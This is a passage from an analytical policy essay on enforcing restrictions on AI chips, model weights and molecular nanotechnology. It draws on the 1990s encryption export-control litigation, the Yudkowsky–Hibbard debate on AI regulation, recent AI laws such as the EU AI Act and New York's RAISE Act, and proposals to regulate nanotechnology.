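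The dispute over whether chip tracking works has been partly political. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports a mandate, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster conceded that they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

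Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. Just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress, the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use software that can track where its chips are. This suggests that tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand a capable attacker. In February, Tang and Tran wrote that Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which would leave out the older H100s and H200s.

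The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks or a substitute for them. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Supermicro indictment a week before the vote had given the bill new urgency. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

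In early December 2026, the bill was very close to becoming law. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the last senator whose agreement was needed had approved including it in the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass that package, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

The act is less strict than its supporters sometimes suggest. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States", but the version that the House committee approved lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also allowed American companies to certify that they still controlled their chips. Such a certificate costs much less than a location check but is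 much weaker evidence, so the law's effect will depend on which mechanism the department picks.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which gives owners time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could meet it by ordering surprise inspections. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the president signed the law in December 2026 and the final version kept that deadline, chips could still be exported without such a mechanism until late 2027. The law would do little about chips already in China.

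A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The seller had to identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. Tang and Tran argue that these terms are very hard to audit once the chips are in China, where American officials have little power. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling the H200 under these licences. A location check on any H200 that did arrive would correctly show that it was in China, where its licence allowed it to be, but not who was using it or what they were training.

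## Enforcing a rule on software and knowledge

A location check on a chip works because the chip can be in only one place, but a trained AI model is a file that any number of people can have copies of at once. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The owner may never notice the copying, and the copy can cross a border without going through customs.

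Running the copy still takes hardware, but far less than training the model did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold those trillion weights. The MIRI draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside declared facilities. A thief could therefore run a stolen model without having to declare any chips, even under one of the strictest hardware limits yet proposed, though only for a modest number of users.

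### Ideas, code, weights and conduct

A law on AI software could restrict published ideas, source code, model weights or the conduct of a known company, and some of these are much easier for a government to control than others.

Published ideas, such as a better training method, are the hardest to control. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2003) wrote that important algorithms had proved "impossible to keep secret for any length of time". The history of cryptography supports him. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, governments and armed forces closely guarded the subject for much of its history, but within about twenty years it became an ordinary branch of applied mathematics.

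Source code is the human-readable text of a program. It is easy to copy, but the code for training a leading AI model is of little use without data and thousands of chips.

Model weights are a more promising target, because nobody can work them out by reading a paper. Anyone who wants them has to pay for a training run or get a copy from somebody who did. As long as only a few companies hold a powerful model's weights, a government can tell those companies how to guard them. It loses that control if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

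A law can also require a known company to test its models, keep records, report accidents or ask permission before a release. Officials can enforce such a rule without searching for copies, because they know where the company is. But the rule doesn't bind people who later obtain the model.

### The American attempt to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence for it. A State Department official later told the courts that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

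In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years, then closed the case in early 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred others, but it could not have removed the copies already in circulation.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission before releasing it. He had written it up as an academic paper, as source code, and as English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. In June 1995, after he had sued, it explained that it restricted the code and the instructions but not the paper.

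The rules drew other odd distinctions. They covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short code that nobody can reverse. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption program, which he thought made the distinction absurd. Later rules let people export source code printed on paper but not the same code on a disk, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan.

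In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs, so the constitutional protection of speech covers it. It treated the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak. American courts accept such rules only with strict safeguards, and the licensing scheme had few. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who faced no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

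According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the ruling less than five months after issuing it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules on open source encryption software before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the trial judge held that he had no standing to sue.

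In 1996 the government had also moved most licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department, just before the trial judge held the State Department's rules unconstitutional. In 1997 the same judge ordered the Commerce Department to stop enforcing its new rules against Snuffle, but suspended her order during the appeal. Bernstein therefore kept winning in court for years without ending the controls, and no appeals court ruling in his favour survives.

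Several pressures together defeated the controls, and the court record does not show which mattered most. The lawsuit probably contributed, since the government gave way while a rehearing was pending. Businesses also wanted encryption for trade over the internet, and the National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch in a brief to the appeals court. And with programs like PGP already abroad, requiring a licence could do little to keep encryption from foreigners.

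The rule also burdened people who tried to obey it. The Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later licence applications.

### How far the encryption case applies to AI

Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages, and an encryption program runs on an ordinary personal computer, so once the code was public, the government had no other scarce input to control. AI training still needs scarce chips, so a government may be able to restrict it even if everybody knows the method. Restricting someone who already has a model's weights, however, is much more like restricting PGP.

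Even if the ruling had not been withdrawn, it would be a weaker precedent for model weights than for source code. The judges relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs directly. Model weights resemble object code because nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand an idea from them. A developer could still argue that researchers learn from published weights, and a court might agree.

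The court left two other ways for a government to defend a control. It noted that the Supreme Court had suggested an exception for publications that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The government had not invoked that exception against Bernstein. Officials might invoke it against the release of a very dangerous model, though they would need evidence about that model. The judges also contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, which a city can require even of a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant. A permit for a large training run looks more like a building permit than a permit to publish does, so a law restricting training probably has a better chance in an American court than one restricting the release of weights.

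### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly tried to control weights as well. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, was mainly about chips, but it also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Under the rule, cloud providers were also to treat it as a warning sign if a company headquartered in certain countries used their services to train such a model.

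The control had large exemptions. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in the United States and some allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt whatever their size, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one.

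That last exemption makes sense, since a licence achieves little if people can freely download something better. But it also meant that the control covered fewer models each time somebody published a stronger open one. A Chinese developer could free an American company's closed model from the licence requirement by releasing a better open model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not formally rescinded it. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters to keep checking their transactions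 against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case and could change its mind.

BIS finally rescinded the rule in November 2026, when it issued the new controls on remote access. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the rescission covers the controls on weights and lists no replacement for them in the new rule. The control on weights was law for 22 months but was never enforced, so its history doesn't show whether such a control can work.

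A licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft in any case, because people who steal model weights bypass the licensing process. The rule's security conditions for weights stored abroad addressed that risk more directly.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. It can delete the file from its own website, and a court can order other sites to do the same, but neither step affects the copies people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99.9 per cent delete it on request, ten copies remain, and any holder can pass one on. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with further training that costs far less than the original run.

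A government that wants to restrict an open model therefore has to act before its release. The developer is usually a known organisation with a lot of expensive hardware, and officials can examine the model or forbid its publication. They can't do this to a developer in another country. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and an American law could at most make them harder to use in the United States.

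In the autumn of 2026 the best closed models were clearly ahead of the best open ones. For a regulator, this lag is more useful measured in months than in test points. If open models match a closed model's dangerous ability after *L* months, a rule on closed weights can keep that ability from the public for at most about *L* months. With a six-month lag, officials who took four months to discover the ability would have two months left to prepare defences. Officials may also overestimate the lag if they measure it on general tests, because open models could catch up sooner in one dangerous field than in the rest.

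### Yudkowsky's argument about verifiable laws

Even a government that could control every copy of a model would have to decide what to require of its developers. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a law could guarantee safe AI only if courts could verify that developers had obeyed it and obeying it was enough to make the AI safe. He did not believe any law could meet both conditions.

Yudkowsky began with a case where a court could verify compliance. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommend that a device able to copy itself encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles the plan. An inspector can find out fairly easily whether a device does this. Checking whether an AI had certain design features that Yudkowsky recommended would be harder but possible. He saw no way to check whether the AI's programmers had avoided fooling themselves in what they told it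 about right and wrong.

His analogy was a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. Programmers who grasp the idea will try to do this without a law, and the law can only force the others to write code that "looks modular, but probably isn't".

He also expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. Nearly every proposal he had heard involved some "unbreakable" restraint on the AI, and he objected that an AI that wanted to break its restraints would already be a failure. A board of expert reviewers might catch mistakes by a leading project less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on every more competent project. He preferred informal pressure from people who could use lists of design features and test results but were free to judge a project as a whole.

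His argument sets a very high standard. Laws on aircraft and medicines do not guarantee safety either, but they are useful if they prevent some accidents. He would probably have answered that one unsafe AI is enough to cause a disaster. Even so, a law that cut that risk from 20 per cent to 15 would be worth having, unless it did more harm elsewhere.

### The challenge of 2003 and Hibbard's answer

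Yudkowsky lowered the standard two years later. On 26 May 2003 he challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe "Singularity" (the transition to a world with AI far beyond human ability) if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate of AI regulation had met the challenge so far. Replying to Hibbard's critique on 10 May, Yudkowsky (2003) had already written that no guidelines of his could make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them. He also doubted that government workers could look at an AI's design and tell whether it was safe.

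Hibbard had already pointed out that officials judge the safety of nuclear power stations. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI might. But a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence until the designer shows that the design is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

Hibbard (2003) responded to the challenge on 29 May, after admitting that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement. His rule would apply to any machine that could learn and perform about 10¹⁵ or more operations a second. Its makers could initially give it only the goal of human happiness, as measured by a program that experts had trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could get exemptions, subject to inspection.

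He offered a strict and a looser way to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, with reviewers overseen by the national academies of science and engineering. Under the looser version, licensed private projects could build them too, but with inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied. To catch illegal projects, he proposed that powerful chips should stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and that police should recruit informers among AI designers. Treaties and an international inspectorate would cover other countries.

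The rule about happiness illustrates Yudkowsky's argument more than it answers it. An inspector could confirm that a machine contained a happiness detector, but not that the machine would make people happy. A system rewarded whenever a program detects a smile might learn to produce smiles in ways its designers would hate.

The licensing scheme is a better answer because it is specific and inspectors could check most of it without a theory of safe AI. They would check who owned the computers and whether the owner had a licence. The scheme would improve the chances of safety only if licensed designers are better than the people it stops.

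Hibbard's numbers are out of date. A single H100 reaches his threshold at peak speed, so his rule would now cover one chip running a learning program. Graphics cards for video games now far exceed the 10¹² operations a second that he thought would be plenty for ordinary users' chips. He knew the scheme might fail for other reasons. His "wild cards" included a project that reached human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and a dictator who bought a million games consoles and hired AI designers to work in a remote province.

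Yudkowsky's later proposal for a moratorium also meets his challenge, at least in form. A cap on training compute is specific, and a court can decide whether someone exceeded it. Because the cap would stop the most powerful systems from being built, nobody would have to define safe AI. His 2001 argument was about laws on how to build an AI, so he could still hold it in 2023 while asking for a law against building one.

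### What the new AI laws make checkable

Legislators in Europe and the United States have since passed laws on the most capable models. These laws require companies to do things that officials can check, rather than trying to define a safe AI.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. A company that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on the model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

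New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement.

| Law | What officials or auditors can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the company notified the Commission, ran tests and reported incidents, and how the model performs in official tests | Dangerous abilities that no test reveals |
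| New York's RAISE Act | Whether the company published a plan and reported known incidents on time | Whether the plan is adequate, and incidents that nobody noticed |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether the company's practice matches its records and promises | Whether a company that keeps its promises has a safe model |

These duties are specific enough to meet the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge, but it is too early to say whether they meet the second half by making a disaster less likely. Incident reports could help a good deal if they reveal small failures before a large one happens. The comparison with modular code still applies, though, because a company can write a safety plan that looks thorough without understanding the danger. Audits reduce this problem, since an auditor can discover that a company didn't follow its plan. An auditor has more trouble discovering that the plan itself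 was wrong, because the field has no agreed standard for how safe a model must be.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum penalty would be $600 million. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is much lower, at about the price of 100 H100s. A leading developer could easily pay that, so New York's law relies more on publicity and on the company's wish to stay on good terms with officials.

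All these measures work best on established firms, which have assets to fine, customers they don't want to lose, and staff who may report a violation that managers have hidden. The companies with the most advanced models have all three. For now, they are also the only ones that can afford to train such models, much as Hibbard expected.

The laws are hard to enforce against someone who downloads an open model and modifies it at home, or who steals a copy of a closed one. Such people may have no customers and no assets worth seizing, and officials may not know they exist. Foreign military laboratories can ignore the laws, and so can foreign companies that do no business in the places that passed them. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an open model from the market, but the order doesn't delete copies that other people already have.

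## Enforcing a rule on nanotechnology

The new AI laws apply to known companies with products on sale, but molecular manufacturing still has no products or industry. Nobody has publicly shown a working nanofactory.

No country appears to have a law specifically against molecular manufacturing. General rules on chemicals, laboratory safety and weapons would cover parts of the work, but nobody wrote them with nanofactories in mind. The US Congress came closest to the subject in 2003, but the relevant passages only called for studies. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts that the House passed a bill calling for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies", including for machines that copy themselves and the distribution of molecular manufacturing. The final act, as quoted in the book, required the National Research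 Council to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible.

### A technology with no known chokepoint

Governments can control AI chips through the few factories that make them, but nobody knows which tools, materials or skills a nanofactory would require. The most important companies to regulate might be suppliers of synthetic DNA if nanofactories are developed from DNA nanotechnology, or microscope makers if they are developed from scanning probe microscopy. A government that guessed wrong would burden one field and leave the other unrestricted.

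The tools in use when the debate began were hard to restrict. In the law journal article *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) listed these tools as computers and two kinds of scanning probe microscope, which he called inexpensive and often homemade. A nuclear weapons programme needs a large enrichment plant and a chemical weapons programme needs unusual ingredients, but Reynolds saw nothing comparable for inspectors to look for in a nanotechnology laboratory. He thought someone could easily hide a research programme among ordinary electronics or biotechnology projects.

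ETC Group, a critic of nanotechnology, reported in *The Big Down* (2003) that a single company, Veeco, had almost 90 per cent of the world market for high-resolution atomic force microscopes and related instruments, and that a basic model cost about $175,000. A government might have been able to track most of these instruments by making Veeco report its customers. But those reports would have missed laboratories that built their own microscopes, and because most buyers want the instrument for ordinary research, officials could have inferred little about a buyer's intentions from a sale.

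A better chokepoint may appear once someone finds a route that works. Reynolds expected distinctive equipment to emerge as the research advanced, but thought it would then be too late for a credible ban. He didn't explain why, and American chip controls show that a government can start restricting a technology after an industry has grown up around it. A stronger reason for his pessimism is that a nanofactory might make all the parts of another nanofactory, whereas a chip factory cannot make the ASML machines that the next chip factory needs. A nanofactory's owner would then no longer depend on whatever had been scarce. The government would therefore have to act after the route became clear but before the first factory could reproduce itself. That period might last years if early devices were slow and unreliable, but nobody can tell in advance.

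### Reynolds on prohibition and military secrecy

Reynolds compared three policies: a complete ban, confinement to secret military research, and modest regulation with open civilian research. He favoured the third.

His first objection to a ban was that it would be hard to define. A law against building assemblers would allow nearly all the research leading up to them and would only drive the last stage underground. A law broad enough to cover that research would also cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology. His second objection was that research is easy to conceal. His third was that officials would have to approve in advance any project close to the forbidden area, which would slow lawful research without finding unlawful research.

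Reynolds thought the biggest problem with a ban was that it has to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999 per cent of the research but missed a few projects sponsored by rogue states, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would lack countermeasures. Yudkowsky made the same argument about catalytic technologies, and neither counted delaying the first success as a benefit of a ban.

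To confine nanotechnology to the military, the government could draw researchers into classified projects, discourage civilian work, and pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Reynolds understood the attraction, since steamships and repeating rifles had given Western countries an enormous military advantage in the nineteenth century and secrecy might preserve a similar lead for a time.

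He used two cases from the nuclear programme to show how awkward such a law can be. A small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its invention contained a highly classified idea. Its staff could not lawfully keep using their own invention without security clearance. In 1953 a scientist who had left the weapons programme five years earlier asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a secure safe to hold calculations he had done and thought must be secret. He had no clearance, so he had broken the law by doing them.

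These embarrassing cases don't show that nuclear secrecy failed. Reynolds had a better argument in the history of nanotechnology. Drexler at first kept quiet about his ideas because he feared where they might lead. He then realised that other people could have the same ideas, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. Even when secrecy prevents leaks, it can't prevent independent discovery, and experiments in nanotechnology need much less equipment than experiments with uranium.

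Reynolds also expected secret work to be less safe, because fewer people could find its mistakes, and he disliked the thought of the Pentagon deciding who got a cure for cancer. He conceded that secrecy was less dangerous than a ban, because a ban would leave other countries helpless if a hostile state developed the technology, while a country with its own military programme would at worst be behind.

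### The biotechnology precedent

Reynolds supported his preference for modest rules with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's claim that "overregulation produces underregulation". Sunstein argued that officials often fail to apply very strict laws because the burden would be too great. His example was the American workplace safety agency, which had controlled only ten toxic substances because the law required such severe limits on them.

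Reynolds offered the rules on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms, as a model of moderation. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to work with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some colleagues feared he might create an infectious form of cancer, and he agreed to wait. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to experiments that might produce deadly bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally observed the halt until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety guidelines in 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the fears faded. Many companies followed the rules even though they didn't have to.

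This history shows that mild rules can win wide compliance, but not that strict ones would have failed, because the United States never tried a general ban on the research. Where biotechnology did face strict limits, people seem to have obeyed them. The halt of 1974 was a complete ban on a small group of experiments, and it held without any police. In the 1980s, according to an account that Freitas and Merkle quote, the American authorities prohibited the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. For a few years this delayed the use of oil-eating bacteria to clean up pollution, and then scientists produced improved strains without genetic engineering. They avoided the rule lawfully, with no sign of the secret work or lax enforcement we would expect if Reynolds were right. Sunstein's point probably holds for laws that give officials more cases than they can handle,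 but it doesn't hold for strict laws in general.

The precedent's more serious weakness is that the danger turned out to be small. Reynolds himself wrote that the early critics' fears had never become a real threat. Almost any rule looks successful when there was little to prevent, so the NIH guidelines are weak evidence of how well self-regulation would work on a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

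The American guidelines for biologists also dealt with accidents, whereas Reynolds thought the real problem with nanotechnology was "not accident, but abuse". A biologist who fears an accident has good reason to follow a safety guideline, but someone making a weapon does not. The Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological weapons programme in the same years, and the American guidelines did nothing to stop it. Reynolds noted that by 2003 scientists could build viruses in ordinary laboratories, a danger he considered perhaps more immediate than nanotechnology.

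Attaching rules to grants, as the NIH did, might still work for nanotechnology. The NIH paid for much of the research it regulated, so it could enforce its rules through funding even though it could not do so by controlling equipment. In 2000, James Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, similarly proposed that funding agencies, including military ones, require a promise of safe practice before paying for advanced nanotechnology. This would give governments some control over university laboratories long before anyone knew which tools mattered, but no control over projects with their own money.

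### Safety built into the design

Von Ehr was endorsing the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. The institute, which Drexler founded to promote and study nanotechnology, began drafting them at a workshop in 1999, using the biotechnology rules as a model. Their central rule, which Kurzweil endorsed, is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Under the guidelines, designers should build this limit into the device, so that it doesn't depend on users behaving well.

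One safeguard is to encrypt the device's blueprint, the stored instructions for making another. In an unencrypted blueprint, a copying error changes a single instruction, and the altered device may still work. Suppose a population of devices makes a trillion copies, with an error in one copy in a million. If one in a thousand of those million errors produces a device that works but behaves differently, there will be a thousand working mutants, and those that copy themselves fastest will spread. With suitable encryption, one wrong digit in the stored blueprint scrambles a large part of the decoded one. The faulty device then can't build anything, so there are no working mutants for natural selection to act on.

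The guidelines list several other safeguards, which fail in similar ways against a determined opponent:

| Safeguard | How it works | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted blueprint | A copying error makes the plan useless | A designer who has the key or leaves out the encryption |
| Artificial "vitamin" or fuel | The device needs a substance that doesn't exist in nature, so it can't multiply outdoors | Anyone who can supply the substance or design a device without the need |
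| Broadcast instructions | Copying stops when the transmitter stops | Anyone with a transmitter and the codes |
| Audit trail | The system records each copy, so investigators can trace it | An operator who disables the record |
| Termination date | The device stops working on a set date | A designer who leaves out the date |

Yudkowsky considered the encryption rule easier to verify than a rule on safe AI. An inspector could test for encryption by changing one digit of the stored plan and checking whether the device could still make a working copy.

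However, the inspector can only test devices that developers submit, and a developer who ignores the rule won't submit one. The guidelines offer little against such a developer. They recommend criminal penalties for misuse where appropriate, and are meant to put irresponsible developers at a disadvantage in getting technology and selling products. That might influence a company, but it would matter less to a weapons programme, which doesn't need customers. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* lists military nanotechnology among the possible causes of "planetary Armageddon", and encryption would do nothing to prevent it. Hughes also described these design standards and the idea of protective nanomachines, but still expected the release of destructive devices to become a real threat eventually.

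Even honest developers have so far had nobody to check their work. The fourth version of the guidelines, from 2004, consists of scorecards that professionals, companies and regulators can use to assess themselves. Self-assessment is reasonable while the technology does not exist, but it would be a weak safeguard if the technology were developed.

### Separate rules for factories and products

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small group that studied the effects of molecular manufacturing, proposed controlling nanofactories and their products separately. People could own a self-contained nanofactory with built-in limits, while a central authority controlled which kinds of product it would make. Weapons and unrestricted nanofactories would need a great deal of scrutiny, and products such as kettles would need little or none. The Foresight Guidelines would similarly restrict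 the means of production to responsible developers but leave access to products open unless it threatened global security.

CRN distinguished a nanofactory from grey goo. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes its explanation that a free-living replicator would have to move about, protect itself from its surroundings, carry a full set of plans, digest whatever chemicals it found, and build copies from them. A nanofactory needs only the last of these abilities, and its tiny fabricators would stop working if someone removed or unplugged them. CRN concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. That claim is too confident, since nobody has built these machines, but the argument does suggest that the factory itself could be fairly safe to own.

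The limits are hard to maintain because they have to withstand millions of owners. Suppose there are a million nanofactories, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of belonging to somebody who can remove its restrictions. The chance that at least one owner succeeds is about 63 per cent. That owner could then make unrestricted factories for other people. CRN itself feared that irresponsible hobbyists might release modified replicators for the challenge, as some people do with computer viruses.

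CRN could reply that a ban would be worse. In February 2003 it argued in Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would drive research underground and might create "a dangerous and unstable black market". People who can buy a legal nanofactory have less reason to look for an illegal one, so wide availability would shrink that market. But it would also give people who want to tamper with nanofactories many more machines to practise on. CRN's plan is therefore safer than a ban only if removing the restrictions from a legal factory is about as hard as building an illegal one from scratch.

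### Freitas on bans and defences

Robert Freitas, who helped write the Foresight Guidelines, argued that blocking research into molecular manufacturing would make the world more dangerous. He believed that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences, so nobody would be ready when an attack came.

Freitas quoted a story from Reynolds as evidence that broad bans backfire. In 1875 Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets, and in the Second World War German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around". The story is weak evidence because the law restricted private experimenters and did not stop the British government from developing missiles. Nearly seventy years of other decisions also separated the ban from the attacks.

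Freitas did support some prohibitions. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial creatures that forage and copy themselves, with exemptions for biology and computer simulations. He wanted the law to treat nanotechnology as it treats explosives. Anyone may buy a road flare, but only licensed professionals may use certain fireworks, and treaties limit nuclear bombs to a few countries. To deal with people who broke the law anyway, he recommended better monitoring and defences prepared in advance.

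A ban on foraging replicators should be easy to obey, since CRN thought such machines had essentially no military or commercial value. But it would address one of the less likely dangers. Freitas quoted Drexler and CRN's Chris Phoenix, who wrote in 2004 that nanotechnology weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment, which they saw as a problem for arms control. A country that expects its rivals to build such weapons has a strong motive to cheat, and a ban on replicators does not reduce that motive.

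Whether open development is safer than a broad ban depends largely on how good the defences become. Suppose that open development would give twenty groups the ability to attack, and that a ban would cut this to two but leave the world with no defences. If every group is equally likely to attack, open development is safer only if the defences stop more than 90 per cent of attacks. In general, if *N* groups would have the ability without a ban and *n* would have it under one, the defences must stop a share greater than

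1 − *n* / *N*.

The defences have to improve as the ban becomes more effective. Freitas accepted that a completely effective ban might avoid the danger, but he didn't think one was feasible.

He thought the defences people already use against harmful organisms have mechanical counterparts that should work at least as well. But Covid-19 has since killed millions of people despite the rapid development of vaccines, so defences that work only as well as existing ones might not be enough. Freitas and Merkle also record Joy's objection that a nanotechnological shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone would try to deploy it. Developing one would require much of the knowledge needed for an attack, and its owners might turn it against other people.

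By late 2003 Joy himself was talking about giving "the good guys a head start", which is close to Freitas's proposal to speed up responsible groups and hold back "nations of concern". Holding those countries back again requires a government to find something it can withhold from them, and at present nobody knows what that would be.

### The ETC Group's moratorium

The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Winnipeg, had different worries. It used the name "Atomtechnology" for everything from nanoparticles in cosmetics to molecular manufacturing. Of any new technology, it first asked who owned it, who controlled it and who would benefit. It argued that past industrial revolutions had enriched a few people and at first made many others poorer, citing falling wages in Britain between 1760 and 1845. It feared that a handful of companies would gain control of the economy's basic materials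 while nobody knew how the new particles affected people's health.

In January 2003, the group called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, which is a matter of ordinary product safety. It also said that molecular manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", without broad public understanding and assessment. Both demands followed from the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before science has proved it, and developers have to show that their technology is safe. To carry out the assessment, the group proposed a legally binding international convention for evaluating new technologies.

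Critics often described the group's proposal as broader than it was. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* said that the group wanted an immediate and comprehensive worldwide moratorium on developing nanotechnology, but its report would have let most laboratory research continue. The report was not mainly about grey goo either. The group's director, Pat Mooney, told Times Higher Education, in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, that he was more concerned about modified living material, because organisms can already reproduce.

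Reynolds's argument that a ban must be perfect doesn't apply to much of the ETC Group's case. Monopoly, pollution and lost jobs grow with the amount of production, so a moratorium could reduce them even if a few laboratories disobeyed it. The large companies that the group distrusted are also the easiest developers for a government to find. The argument does apply to the group's fear that nanotechnology would make weapons of mass destruction worse, since a state that wanted such weapons could keep developing nanotechnology in secret. The group's policy recommendations don't include a way to detect this.

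They are also vague about when the halt on molecular manufacturing would end. The group wanted an open and democratic assessment that included the people most at risk, but said the conditions for one did not yet exist. A government could therefore keep the halt in place for decades while calling it temporary. Reynolds cited a study for Greenpeace that called a nanotechnology moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging", but also warned that governments might impose one anyway if the industry failed to regulate itself.

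The group rejected the premise, shared by Reynolds and Freitas, that nanotechnology could not be stopped. One of its "laws" of technology was that the introduction of a new technology "is not inevitable". Reynolds thought regulation could only influence how nanotechnology developed. More than twenty years later, molecular manufacturing still hasn't arrived, although no government is known to have imposed the halt. This is a poor test of either view. The technology may be much harder than its supporters believed, or few people may have funded serious attempts, and neither would show what happens when someone able to build a nanofactory faces a law against it.

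## Who keeps developing under a restriction

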